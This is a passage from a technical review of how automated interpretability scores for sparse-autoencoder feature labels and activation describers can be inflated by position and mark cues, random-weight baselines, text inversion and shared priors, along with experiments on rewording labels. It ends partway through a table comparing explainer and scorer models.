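When Chen assumed instead that the marks were placed uniformly at random, the rule's score fell to 0.880. A drop of about this size is expected, because inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average. Chance would put one on the ninth of 17 tokens about a fifth of the time, and the rule would wrongly accept those texts. The rule's average is still above the language models' 0.838, but it scored higher than they did on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Its large lead therefore depends on the rebuilt positions, though without them it still does about as well as the language models.

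The same cropping would help a simulator score well without reading the description. Suppose that twenty texts each have a single active token, always in the centre and equally strong, and five texts have none. A simulator that predicts activity only on the centre token of every text is wrong about five of the 425 tokens, and its correlation with the true activations is 0.89. On the real texts, the same prediction gives an average correlation of 0.732, because neighbouring tokens are often active too and the peaks vary in strength. Neuronpedia doesn't store simulation scores for these features, so 0.732 is only what a simulator could score this way.

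### The number of marks

A rule can also ignore the description and just count the marked tokens. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, inactive texts have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as activating ones. EleutherAI had likewise planned to use the average number of marked tokens. But the code that Chen examined uses the average number of *active* tokens, rounded up. This is larger, because tokens below the 30% threshold are active but don't get marked. Inactive texts ended up with 3.6 marks on average and activating texts with 1.9.

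A rule that rejects any example with exactly the number of marks used for inactive texts scores 0.969. This is the more reliable of the two fuzzing results, since the count follows from the stored activations and doesn't depend on the seed. Giving inactive and activating texts the same average number of marks wouldn't completely remove the cue. If every inactive text had exactly two marks and activating texts had anywhere from one to five, a count of two would still be evidence that a text was inactive.

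Some newer Neuronpedia runs, on Google's Gemma 2, use texts of 127 tokens where the peak can fall anywhere. On these texts, the centre rule scores 0.552, barely better than guessing, but the count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This is a small sample of 27 runs on 12 features.

The current version of delphi has a different fault. By default it no longer centres the peak in its 32-token texts, but it always marks the 25th token of an inactive text. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so rejecting every text marked there scores 0.978. Centring the texts puts the real peaks on that token, so the rule no longer works, but the code also adds a mark in another fixed place, and a rule using that mark reaches 0.994. Chen found this last rule after looking at the data, and built all of these items locally, so there are no language-model scores for comparison.

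Detection avoids the problem because it shows the scorer no marks. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, also crops its texts around the peak but leaves them unmarked, so its scorer can't apply any of these rules.

For fuzzing, there is a limit on what any rule that uses only the marks can achieve:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between how often a pattern from the set occurs in activating texts and in inactive ones. If the patterns are distributed identically in both kinds of text, $D$ is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. Chen proposes matching the distributions by giving each inactive text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length, but has not built or tested a set of texts marked this way.

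### Knowing the text but not the token

The order of the texts in OpenAI's simulation test set is another kind of cue. Bills and colleagues released GPT-4's neuron descriptions together with their scoring code, and Chen sampled 400 of the neurons. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts before the random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts and on no token of the rest gets an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160 on the same neurons, and the rule beats them on 287 of the 400.

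GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule, and Chen devised the rule after seeing the data. But the result shows how high a simulator can score by identifying which texts activate a neuron, without identifying which word is responsible.

The correlation can be split to separate these two abilities. It is a pooled correlation, meaning that it covers all the tokens of all the texts together, and it equals

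$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat{B}}$$

The first term is the within-sequence part (a sequence is one text), and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each one's average within each text. The second term is the between-sequence part, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages, weighted by text length. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions.

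For example, the "stop" feature has an activation of 4 on "stop" in "They won't stop calling" and 0 on the other three tokens. In "The soup was cold", its activation is 0 on all four tokens. Three simulators all predict 0 for every token of the second text, but their predictions for the first differ.

| Tokens predicted to be active | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
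| "won't" | −0.286 | 0.143 | −0.143 |
| "stop" | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1 |

A simulator that predicts activity on the whole text gets a respectable score without identifying where the activity occurs. It scores higher than a simulator that picks only a word next to the active one, though most people would consider the second answer closer.

A simulator that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most $\sqrt{B}$. On the OpenAI neurons, Chen found that this ceiling averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score of 0.160. A pooled score of that size therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulator can identify which tokens matter. The between-sequence part still provides some evidence about the description, because a simulator that isn't given the order of the texts normally needs the description to identify the relevant ones, though a vague description of the topic may be enough.

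The split also affects how to interpret comparisons between simulators. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text, on the same neurons, using GPT-4's descriptions. Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and only 0.010 from differences within them. When Chen compared the ranks of the activations instead of their values, Jev had no lead. Jev's training data are undisclosed and could include OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

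### Swapping the descriptions

The shuffled-description control tests the scorer by giving each feature a description written for another feature, while keeping the texts, marks and scorer the same. Any score that remains must come from something other than a description of the right feature.

When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorers random descriptions, the median score fell to 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Real descriptions scored about 0.75, so the scorers were clearly using the descriptions.

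Chen combined the control with texts that lack the position cue. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, usually five activating windows and five random ones per feature, and placed the peak at a random position in each activating window. The simulation scores on these natural windows were:

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real description | 0.331 |
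| Llama 3.1 8B, real description | 0.194 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| Each text's true average activation | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |

Both models lose nearly all of their score when the descriptions are shuffled. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 comes from within texts, so on these windows Jev is mostly identifying tokens. Llama's result is less impressive because it can't be distinguished from choosing the best position for each feature. That comparison is demanding, though, because the choice uses the true activations, which a simulator isn't given.

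Chen first tried to remove the position cue by joining four of Neuronpedia's cropped texts into one passage, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. Recomputing the activations can also go wrong if the special token that normally opens a text is left out, because GPT-2's first real token then produces an extreme activation that dominates the SAE. The recomputed values then had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the opening token was included.

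In fuzzing, the shuffled-description control can miss a scorer's use of cues in the marks. If a scorer gets a label about farming for the "stop" feature, it will probably reject every example, whatever the marks look like. Its balanced accuracy will then be 0.5, even if it would have used the marks to help it decide had the label been roughly right. A score near chance on shuffled descriptions shows that the scorer needs a relevant description, but not that the cues add nothing once it has one. The control is also easy to pass because another feature's description is usually very wrong, so passing it doesn't show whether a scorer would notice the difference between "the word stop" and the exact label.

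### Whether the scorers used the cues

The centre cue does no harm if scorers ignore it, and some evidence suggests they mostly did. A model that judged examples only by the ninth token would have scored 0.979 on the rebuilt marks, well above the language models' scores. The language models also made different mistakes from such a model. Among the first 50 features in Neuronpedia's index, Chen found 16 examples for each of three scorers in which the centre cue pointed to the wrong answer. Eleven were activating texts with no mark in the centre. The scorers accepted nine or ten of these, a rate at least as high as for other activating texts. The other five were inactive texts with a mark in the centre, and the scorers rejected all of them. Sixteen examples are too few to rule out an occasional influence from the cue.

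The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. The language models did somewhat better on features where the count rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This could mean that the models responded to the count, or that features which fire sharply on a single word are easier for both the models and the rule. The fuzzing prompt published by Paulo and colleagues may also contribute, because it tells the scorer to accept an example only if every marked token fits the description. The extra random marks in inactive texts give the scorer more chances to find a token that doesn't fit, which may make those texts easier to reject even if the scorer ignores the count.

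An early observation also suggests that scorers don't readily exploit marks. When EleutherAI introduced fuzzing, it reported that the method "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". Those examples were activating texts with a fixed number of random marks, so a scorer that used such patterns should have had some success.

Even if scorers ignore the marks, cropping could still change which features appear well described. To test this, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for the 49 features on the cropped texts and on the natural windows. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on cropped texts correlated less strongly with the centre rule's scores, at 0.51. Chen had decided beforehand to conclude that cropping distorted the rankings only if the second correlation clearly exceeded the first, so the test did not show distortion.

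This is weak reassurance, because when Chen ran the same test on artificial scores that mixed the two influences, the test did not reliably detect a distortion until the centre rule's weight reached about 0.7. A smaller but still substantial effect could have gone unnoticed. The rankings are also noisy for other reasons, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that they can change when researchers just draw different examples.

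Chen also tested whether cropping changes which of several descriptions of a feature scores best. For 36 of the 49 features, the same description scored best on the cropped texts and on the natural windows. But the best description differed between two halves of the same set of texts about as often as it differed between the two sets, so there was too little data to tell whether cropping had an effect.

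Jev averaged 0.478 on the cropped texts and 0.331 on the natural windows, with lower scores on the natural windows for 44 of the 49 features. The natural windows are longer and include a larger share of random text, so cropping may not account for the whole difference. Still, scores from different pipelines can't be compared directly, even if the pipelines rank features in a similar order.

### A scorer trained on the cropped texts

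As far as is publicly known, the models discussed so far weren't trained on the cropped texts for this task. Training on them rewards a model for learning the cues. Chen trained a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) to predict which tokens fire, given the description and the cropped text. The encoder learned from 360 features and scored 0.526 on 100 others. Moving from the cropped texts to the natural windows lowered its score by 63%, to 0.193, and Jev's by 31%.

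Chen then trained the same model with the description left blank throughout. It reached 0.438 on the cropped texts, 83% of the full model's score. Unlike the explanation-free rules, this model could read the text, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features in general, as well as where the peak usually falls.

Blanking out the descriptions only at test time would have missed this. When Chen did that to the model trained with descriptions, it kept just 12% of its score. That drop may overstate how much the model depends on the description, because it had never seen a blank one and may have failed on unfamiliar input. With shuffled descriptions, which look like the ones it was trained on, it kept 31%, compared with 6% for Jev.

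## Scores reached with an untrained model or without the activation

Even a scorer that uses a description properly can give it a high score for something the model never had to learn. The label "papers" may be correct for a feature that exists only because the word "papers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers. A description of a whole activation may also be correct because its writer inferred the topic from the text, without needing the activation. Researchers can check for these cases by using an untrained model, or by withholding the activation from the writer, and seeing whether the score falls.

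### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied models with their training removed. They used Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the ordinary model and on four altered versions.

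| Version | What differs from the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights have their values from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight matrix is random noise with the mean and variance of the trained one |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the vectors representing tokens keep their trained values |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but every token enters as fresh random numbers, so a word never enters the same way twice |

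The experiment used 100 features drawn at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves showing how well the scorer separated correct from incorrect examples overlapped for the trained and randomised versions. The noise control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results.

The overlap is weaker in small models. At 70 million parameters, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic researchers, who found in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one quite well. Nobody has explained why size matters so much, though Heap and colleagues speculate that features in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to classify.

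Llama was also both explainer and scorer in the noise control, so using one model for both jobs isn't enough to produce a high score when a feature has no pattern to describe. The control also makes it unlikely that Llama was relying on the marks alone, the way a rule that ignores the description can.

Why would a random network have features that anyone can describe? One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most texts. Suppose a token's vector $x$ is a combination of a few entries from a long list, so that $x \approx Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

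$$Wx \approx (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, and an SAE may still be able to find it. Random layers may also add some sparsity. In toy experiments, a small random network produced fairly sparse-looking outputs even from plain noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

### Features that fire on a single token

The features of trained and random models differ in a way that the average score misses. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on every distinct token in its strongest examples. If $p_v$ is the share that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

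$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't increase with depth, so most of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

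In the published examples, a feature of the step-0 model fired on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes, which have little in common except the word. Another fired on "papers". By contrast, a feature from the eighth layer of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies.

In the random models, the more tokens a feature fired on, the worse its description tended to score. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features fired on many different tokens and still scored well. Those features are the best evidence in the study that an SAE found something the model learned in training, but an average over 100 features does not show them.

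Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" depends on context, but its entropy is zero because it never fires on any other token. Fuzzing can't easily distinguish it from a feature that fires on every "stop". Part of the overlap in scores between trained and random models may therefore come from the scoring tasks, which barely test for context.

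A high score for a label on a random network can be correct, as Heap and colleagues largely acknowledge. The network still computes something, and a label such as "papers" may be true of a feature that fires on "papers". Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. A high average score may show that an SAE has found patterns that short phrases describe well, but it doesn't by itself show that training put them there. That would also require a noticeably lower score on a randomised version of the same model.

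Some labels in the sample are bad, though. A random model's feature for the token "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, got a description about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A feature for the letters "lat" got "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits nearly any sentence. The trained model's sample has similar failures.

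### Descriptions written from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether a describer of a single activation does worse without access to that activation. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. If a description contains only what the input text reveals, a person could have read the text instead.

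They tested two kinds of describer, both of which answer a question about activations from another copy of the same model, the target. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy that has had no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for every token of the text. The tasks came from earlier work on these methods. In one, the text mentions a New Zealand fifty-cent coin and the describer has to name the country's currency.

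The baseline was the same model reading the text and the question, with no activations. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. With Llama 3.1 8B throughout, the shares of correct answers were:

| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
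| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

With Llama, LIT and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68 and LIT 0.61. When the model was Llama, LIT did beat the baseline on the two questions about athletes, which may be because LIT's training taught it to answer briefly. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the untrained baseline tends to be wordy.

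The last column shows that the activations contain enough of the text to answer most of these questions. A describer could therefore score well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. Later papers call this text inversion. LIT's scores on these tasks can't rule it out, though the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

### When describer and target know different things

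Li and colleagues then tested the describer on facts that only the target had learned. They invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target, but not the describer, on biographies of them and interviews with them. The target processed only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the describer had to supply that person's attributes from the target's activations.

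In the original data, the attributes match what the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In a shuffled version he comes from France and likes skiing. A third version has made-up names, countries and foods. LIT's accuracy on the country question was:

| Facts the target learned | Answers marked against | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | Those facts | 0.72 |
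| Shuffled | Those facts | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | What is typical for the name | 0.94 |
| Made up | Those facts | 0.00 |

In the shuffled condition, the describer nearly always gave the country that the name suggests and hardly ever the one the target had learned. Country was the extreme case; for favourite food, which is harder to guess from a name, only 17% of answers matched the stereotype.

The 0.03 and the zero are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may not lead the target to represent where he lives. The target could recall many of the made-up facts when asked to complete a sentence about them, but those facts may not have been present in the activations that the describer received. In a related test, even a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations identified the right attribute only 18% to 38% of the time. The 0.94 is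 stronger evidence because it shows where the answers came from.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch, teaching the made-up facts to the describer but not to the target. LIT then gave the right made-up answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because the describer had learned at most ten options per attribute. But the target had never been trained on these invented foods and sports, so even the guesses must have come from the describer.

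In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded by training describers on about a million varied examples. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% with it. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. The text again contained only a name, so the improvement is evidence that some information came from the activations. It is hard to judge how good 14% is because nobody knows how much of the information the activations contained.

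### How a shared prior produces agreement

These experiments had an answer key that revealed the describer's mistakes. Most descriptions of activations have none, so a judge has to decide whether they are right. Suppose the target has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and is processing the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz".

1. The describer sees the name in the text or recovers it from the activation.
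2. From its own training, it associates the name with Pakistan. It writes that the model is thinking about a man from Pakistan.
3. The judge gets the text and the description. Its training data contained much the same associations, so it finds the description convincing.
4. The description scores well, although nothing the target had learned about Mohammad Aziz affected either the description or the verdict.

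Let $p(c)$ be the chance that the describer, knowing only the text, writes description $c$, and let $q(c)$ be the chance that the judge accepts it. If the two decide independently, the expected score is

$$\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

This sum doesn't include the activation. If the describer writes "Pakistan" 90% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the score is at least 0.81, whatever the target's activation encodes. Replacing the activation with one from any other model that had read the same sentence wouldn't change the score.

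Li and colleagues found that the describer's answers matched the stereotype 94% of the time. They checked the answers against a list and used no judge, so we can only infer that a judge would have agreed. That inference seems safe for associations as common as a name and a country, but less safe for unusual ones.

Detection scoring gives feature labels some protection from shared priors because it contrasts activating texts with inactive ones. The shuffled-description control suggests that an expectation about names won't usually help if the label belongs to another feature. A judge that only rates how well a description suits a text has no such contrast, so a shared prior can account for the whole score.

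### What a baseline has to withhold

A text-only baseline withholds the activation, but the comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. In a test on shuffled facts, Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer of the describer and was marked correct if any attempt was right. It scored 24% on favourite sport and 27% on board game, while the text-only baseline, with fewer attempts, scored 3% and 0%. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model as many attempts as Patchscopes, it scored 19% on both.

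The describer's training also has to stay the same when the activation is removed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) applied Karvonen and colleagues' describers to Qwen3, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics, to test whether they could extract what it was withholding. The describer, itself a fine-tuned Qwen3, did reveal censored facts about Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong, but it revealed them more readily without any activations. Its training had apparently loosened the censorship, and the facts came from the describer rather than the activations. An ordinary Qwen3 without that training also did about as well on most prompts when it read the transcript.

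A baseline's result also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions contained something Qwen3-8B could not report when prompted, so they count as privileged by Li and colleagues' definition. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the activations would have added little on these questions for anyone with access to that model. A stricter comparison for Qwen3-8B would be a copy trained equally hard to describe the text, since the NLA's training may have led it to mention things the ordinary model leaves out.

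The visible text must not give away the answer either. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the general principle that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, generate training questions with a language model that splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations might plausibly answer it.

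Jakkli and colleagues kept the text identical but varied the information given to the model. They gave Qwen3 32B either a complete problem or one with a vital fact missing, and collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning in both cases. The describer received only the activations on the fragment. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The describer could still be somewhat sensitive to the activations even when its verdicts are identical. On a different task, Bauer and colleagues found that one of these describers was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No", although the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (AUC 0.83).

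Other tests do show that the activation contributes. Several use models that researchers have fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word isn't in the prompt, and the describer never saw the fine-tuning data, so it can't get the answer from the text or from prior knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues' describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fed the same text to three such models and got three different descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which removes much of what they share, and recovered the word for most of the models.

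Results are more mixed when the question is about a model's reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues asked why Qwen3 was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at roughly 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make it obvious. About 10% of the describer's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues found that the describer scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when reading the full text. Giving the baseline the whole text but the describer only one activation can therefore make activations look less useful than they are.

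Answers also have to be specific enough to be wrong. Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a judge that checks only for truth will accept a description that says almost nothing. This is a practical problem, since Jakkli and colleagues classed 49% of the answers in one set of tests as vague or generic. A describer without the activation can produce such answers just as easily, so a judge that accepts them will not distinguish it from a describer that has the activation.

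## Experiments that reword feature labels or change the models involved

A direct test for bias in a score keeps the feature fixed and changes one other thing. Two labels with the same meaning should get the same score. If one model writes better labels than another, its labels should score higher whichever model does the scoring. Researchers have tested the effect of rewording feature labels fairly directly, but they have published only parts of the comparison needed to test the effect of swapping models.

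### Paraphrasing a label

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests SAE features from Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash wrote a label of one or two sentences for each feature from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. It then wrote three paraphrases of each label, with instructions to keep exactly the same meaning. It scored all four versions on the same held-out texts, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of Puri and colleagues' purity.

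Three further experiments each changed one part of the setup. One used GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini Flash as the explainer. Another varied the collection of texts, using two general web collections, Wikipedia or program code. The third varied the random draw of texts, with five draws per feature. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

The researchers summarize each experiment with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

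$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among the scores of a single feature. An invented example with three features, two wordings and two metrics shows how it behaves.

| | Metric X, wording 1 | Metric X, wording 2 | Metric Y, wording 1 | Metric Y, wording 2 |
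|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Feature B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Feature C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Rewording changes every score by 0.1 under both metrics. The simplest estimate of the ICC is 0.96 for metric X, where scores differ far more between features than between wordings. The same estimate is 0 for metric Y, because scores differ between features no more than changes of 0.1 alone would produce. A low ICC can therefore mean that wording matters a lot or that the metric hardly separates the features.

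By convention, an ICC above 0.75 counts as good and one below 0.5 as poor. The results, with Pythia first and Apertus second, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
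| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

Simulation and detection scores generally changed little when the labels were reworded. On Pythia, the original wording had a slightly higher average simulation score (0.67) than the paraphrases (0.63 to 0.65), but it had no such advantage on Apertus.

The main weakness of this test, as the researchers acknowledge, is that Gemini Flash was both the paraphraser and the scorer. It may have produced paraphrases that it treats as equivalent, so the result may understate how much wording matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini as paraphraser, the ICC fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity, but rose slightly for detection and fuzzing. The confidence intervals overlap for all four metrics, so changing the paraphraser made no clear difference. Gemini Flash was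 still the scorer, however, so it is unknown whether another scorer would treat the paraphrases as equivalent.

The researchers conclude from the low fuzzing figures that fuzzing responds to surface wording. But in this set-up, as with metric Y, there may have been hardly any real differences between features to preserve. The original labels had an average fuzzing score of 0.56 on Pythia and 0.53 on Apertus, where 0.5 is chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 across features. Pure guessing on twenty yes-or-no questions per feature would give the same standard deviation, and the published example scores come in steps of 0.05, which fits twenty questions. Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing score was 0.76, so the result may not carry over to their version.

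The simulation scores are also unusual because the paper defines simulation as a prediction for every token, but its published prompt calls for one number per text from Gemini Flash. A scorer that follows this prompt has to recognize the right texts but not the right tokens, so its answers may be less sensitive to the details of a label.

The experiment shows that ordinary rewording by a language model seldom changes a label's simulation or detection score much. The paraphrases were meant to vary vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the concept fixed, and a text-similarity model rated them as very close to the originals. The language model wasn't asked to make labels sound more technical or more confident, or to add empty phrases. Even a perfect ICC under paraphrase would therefore leave most questions about style open, including whether a scorer prefers a particular style.

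### Identical labels with different scores

Simulation scores depended far more on the choice of texts than on the wording of the label. One Pythia feature got the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five random draws. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time. Anyone comparing two labels for a feature therefore has to score them on the same texts, or the difference between the texts may outweigh the difference between the labels.

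Some of this instability is probably not random. The average simulation score over all Pythia features was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth. With more than 200 features, independent sampling should have produced nearly equal averages. The averages on Apertus were 0.46 and −0.13, and the five draws ranked in the same order on both models. Something shared by all features within a draw must have affected the scores, perhaps a random seed that fixed the order or mixture of the texts. The near-zero ICCs for random draws may therefore exaggerate the effect of chance.

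Conversely, very different labels for one feature sometimes got similar scores. Gemini Flash labelled an Apertus feature four times, using a different text collection each time. The labels described headings and titles, the physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly language, and their simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82 respectively. The paper presents this as an example of stable scores, but the four labels can't all be good descriptions of the feature in general. Each probably fits the texts that most strongly activated the feature in its own collection, and the scorer tested it only on that collection.

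### Length

Paulo and colleagues note that none of the usual scoring methods accounts for label length. A longer label would have an unfair advantage if scorers rewarded length itself, but it may also deserve a higher score because it contains more information.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* has the only direct comparison of label lengths among the experiments in this section. GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer labels than Gemini Flash, which might have confounded the comparison of explainers, so the researchers added a condition that limited labels from both to ten words. Simulation scores fell for both explainers on Apertus and hardly changed on Pythia. The effect on detection is unclear, because the text reports a drop on Apertus but the chart's caption reports minimal effect.

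This does not show a bias towards length, because an explainer with a ten-word limit has to leave things out, so a lower score may be correct. In the "stop" example, a tight limit might reduce "the word stop after don't or won't" to "the word stop", which is a worse label. The default labels were only one or two sentences long, so the experiment also did not test paragraph-length labels.

A test for length bias would add words to a label without adding information. For example, the scorer could rate both "the word stop" and "the word stop, as it appears in a variety of sentences and contexts". The two labels imply the same predictions, so any consistent difference in score would be bias. A second test could add a false detail to check whether the score falls. None of the experiments on feature labels covered here includes either test.

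### Broader and narrower labels for the same feature

Researchers can also change a label by changing what the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label features from only the strongest activating texts, from random activating texts, or from a fixed number in each part of the activation range. They scored the labels on activating texts of all strengths and an equal number of non-activating ones. The median scores were:

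| Texts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the texts that activated a feature most strongly were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest texts would have hidden this weakness. A pipeline that uses the strongest texts both to write and to test labels can therefore give high scores to labels that are too narrow for the feature's whole range.

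One example is a feature that fires on "buffer" and similar words. When Llama saw only the texts that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it saw texts from the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader label that added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. The broader label is partly justified, since the feature does fire on some of those words. But random non-activating texts rarely mention cushions or buffs, so the scores would hardly drop if the label covered too much.

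Labels written from a wider range of activating texts were not always better. For a feature that fires on food and leftovers, the strongest texts led to a recognizable label that scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The whole range led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. A label this vague applies to almost any sentence, so it scores poorly even when the non-activating texts are random.

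### Changing the explainer or the scorer

Paulo and colleagues also tried different models in each role. The table combines their two comparisons. In each, they varied the model in one role and kept Llama 3.1 70B, their default for both roles, in the other. "Claude" is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all figures are medians.

| Explainer | Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
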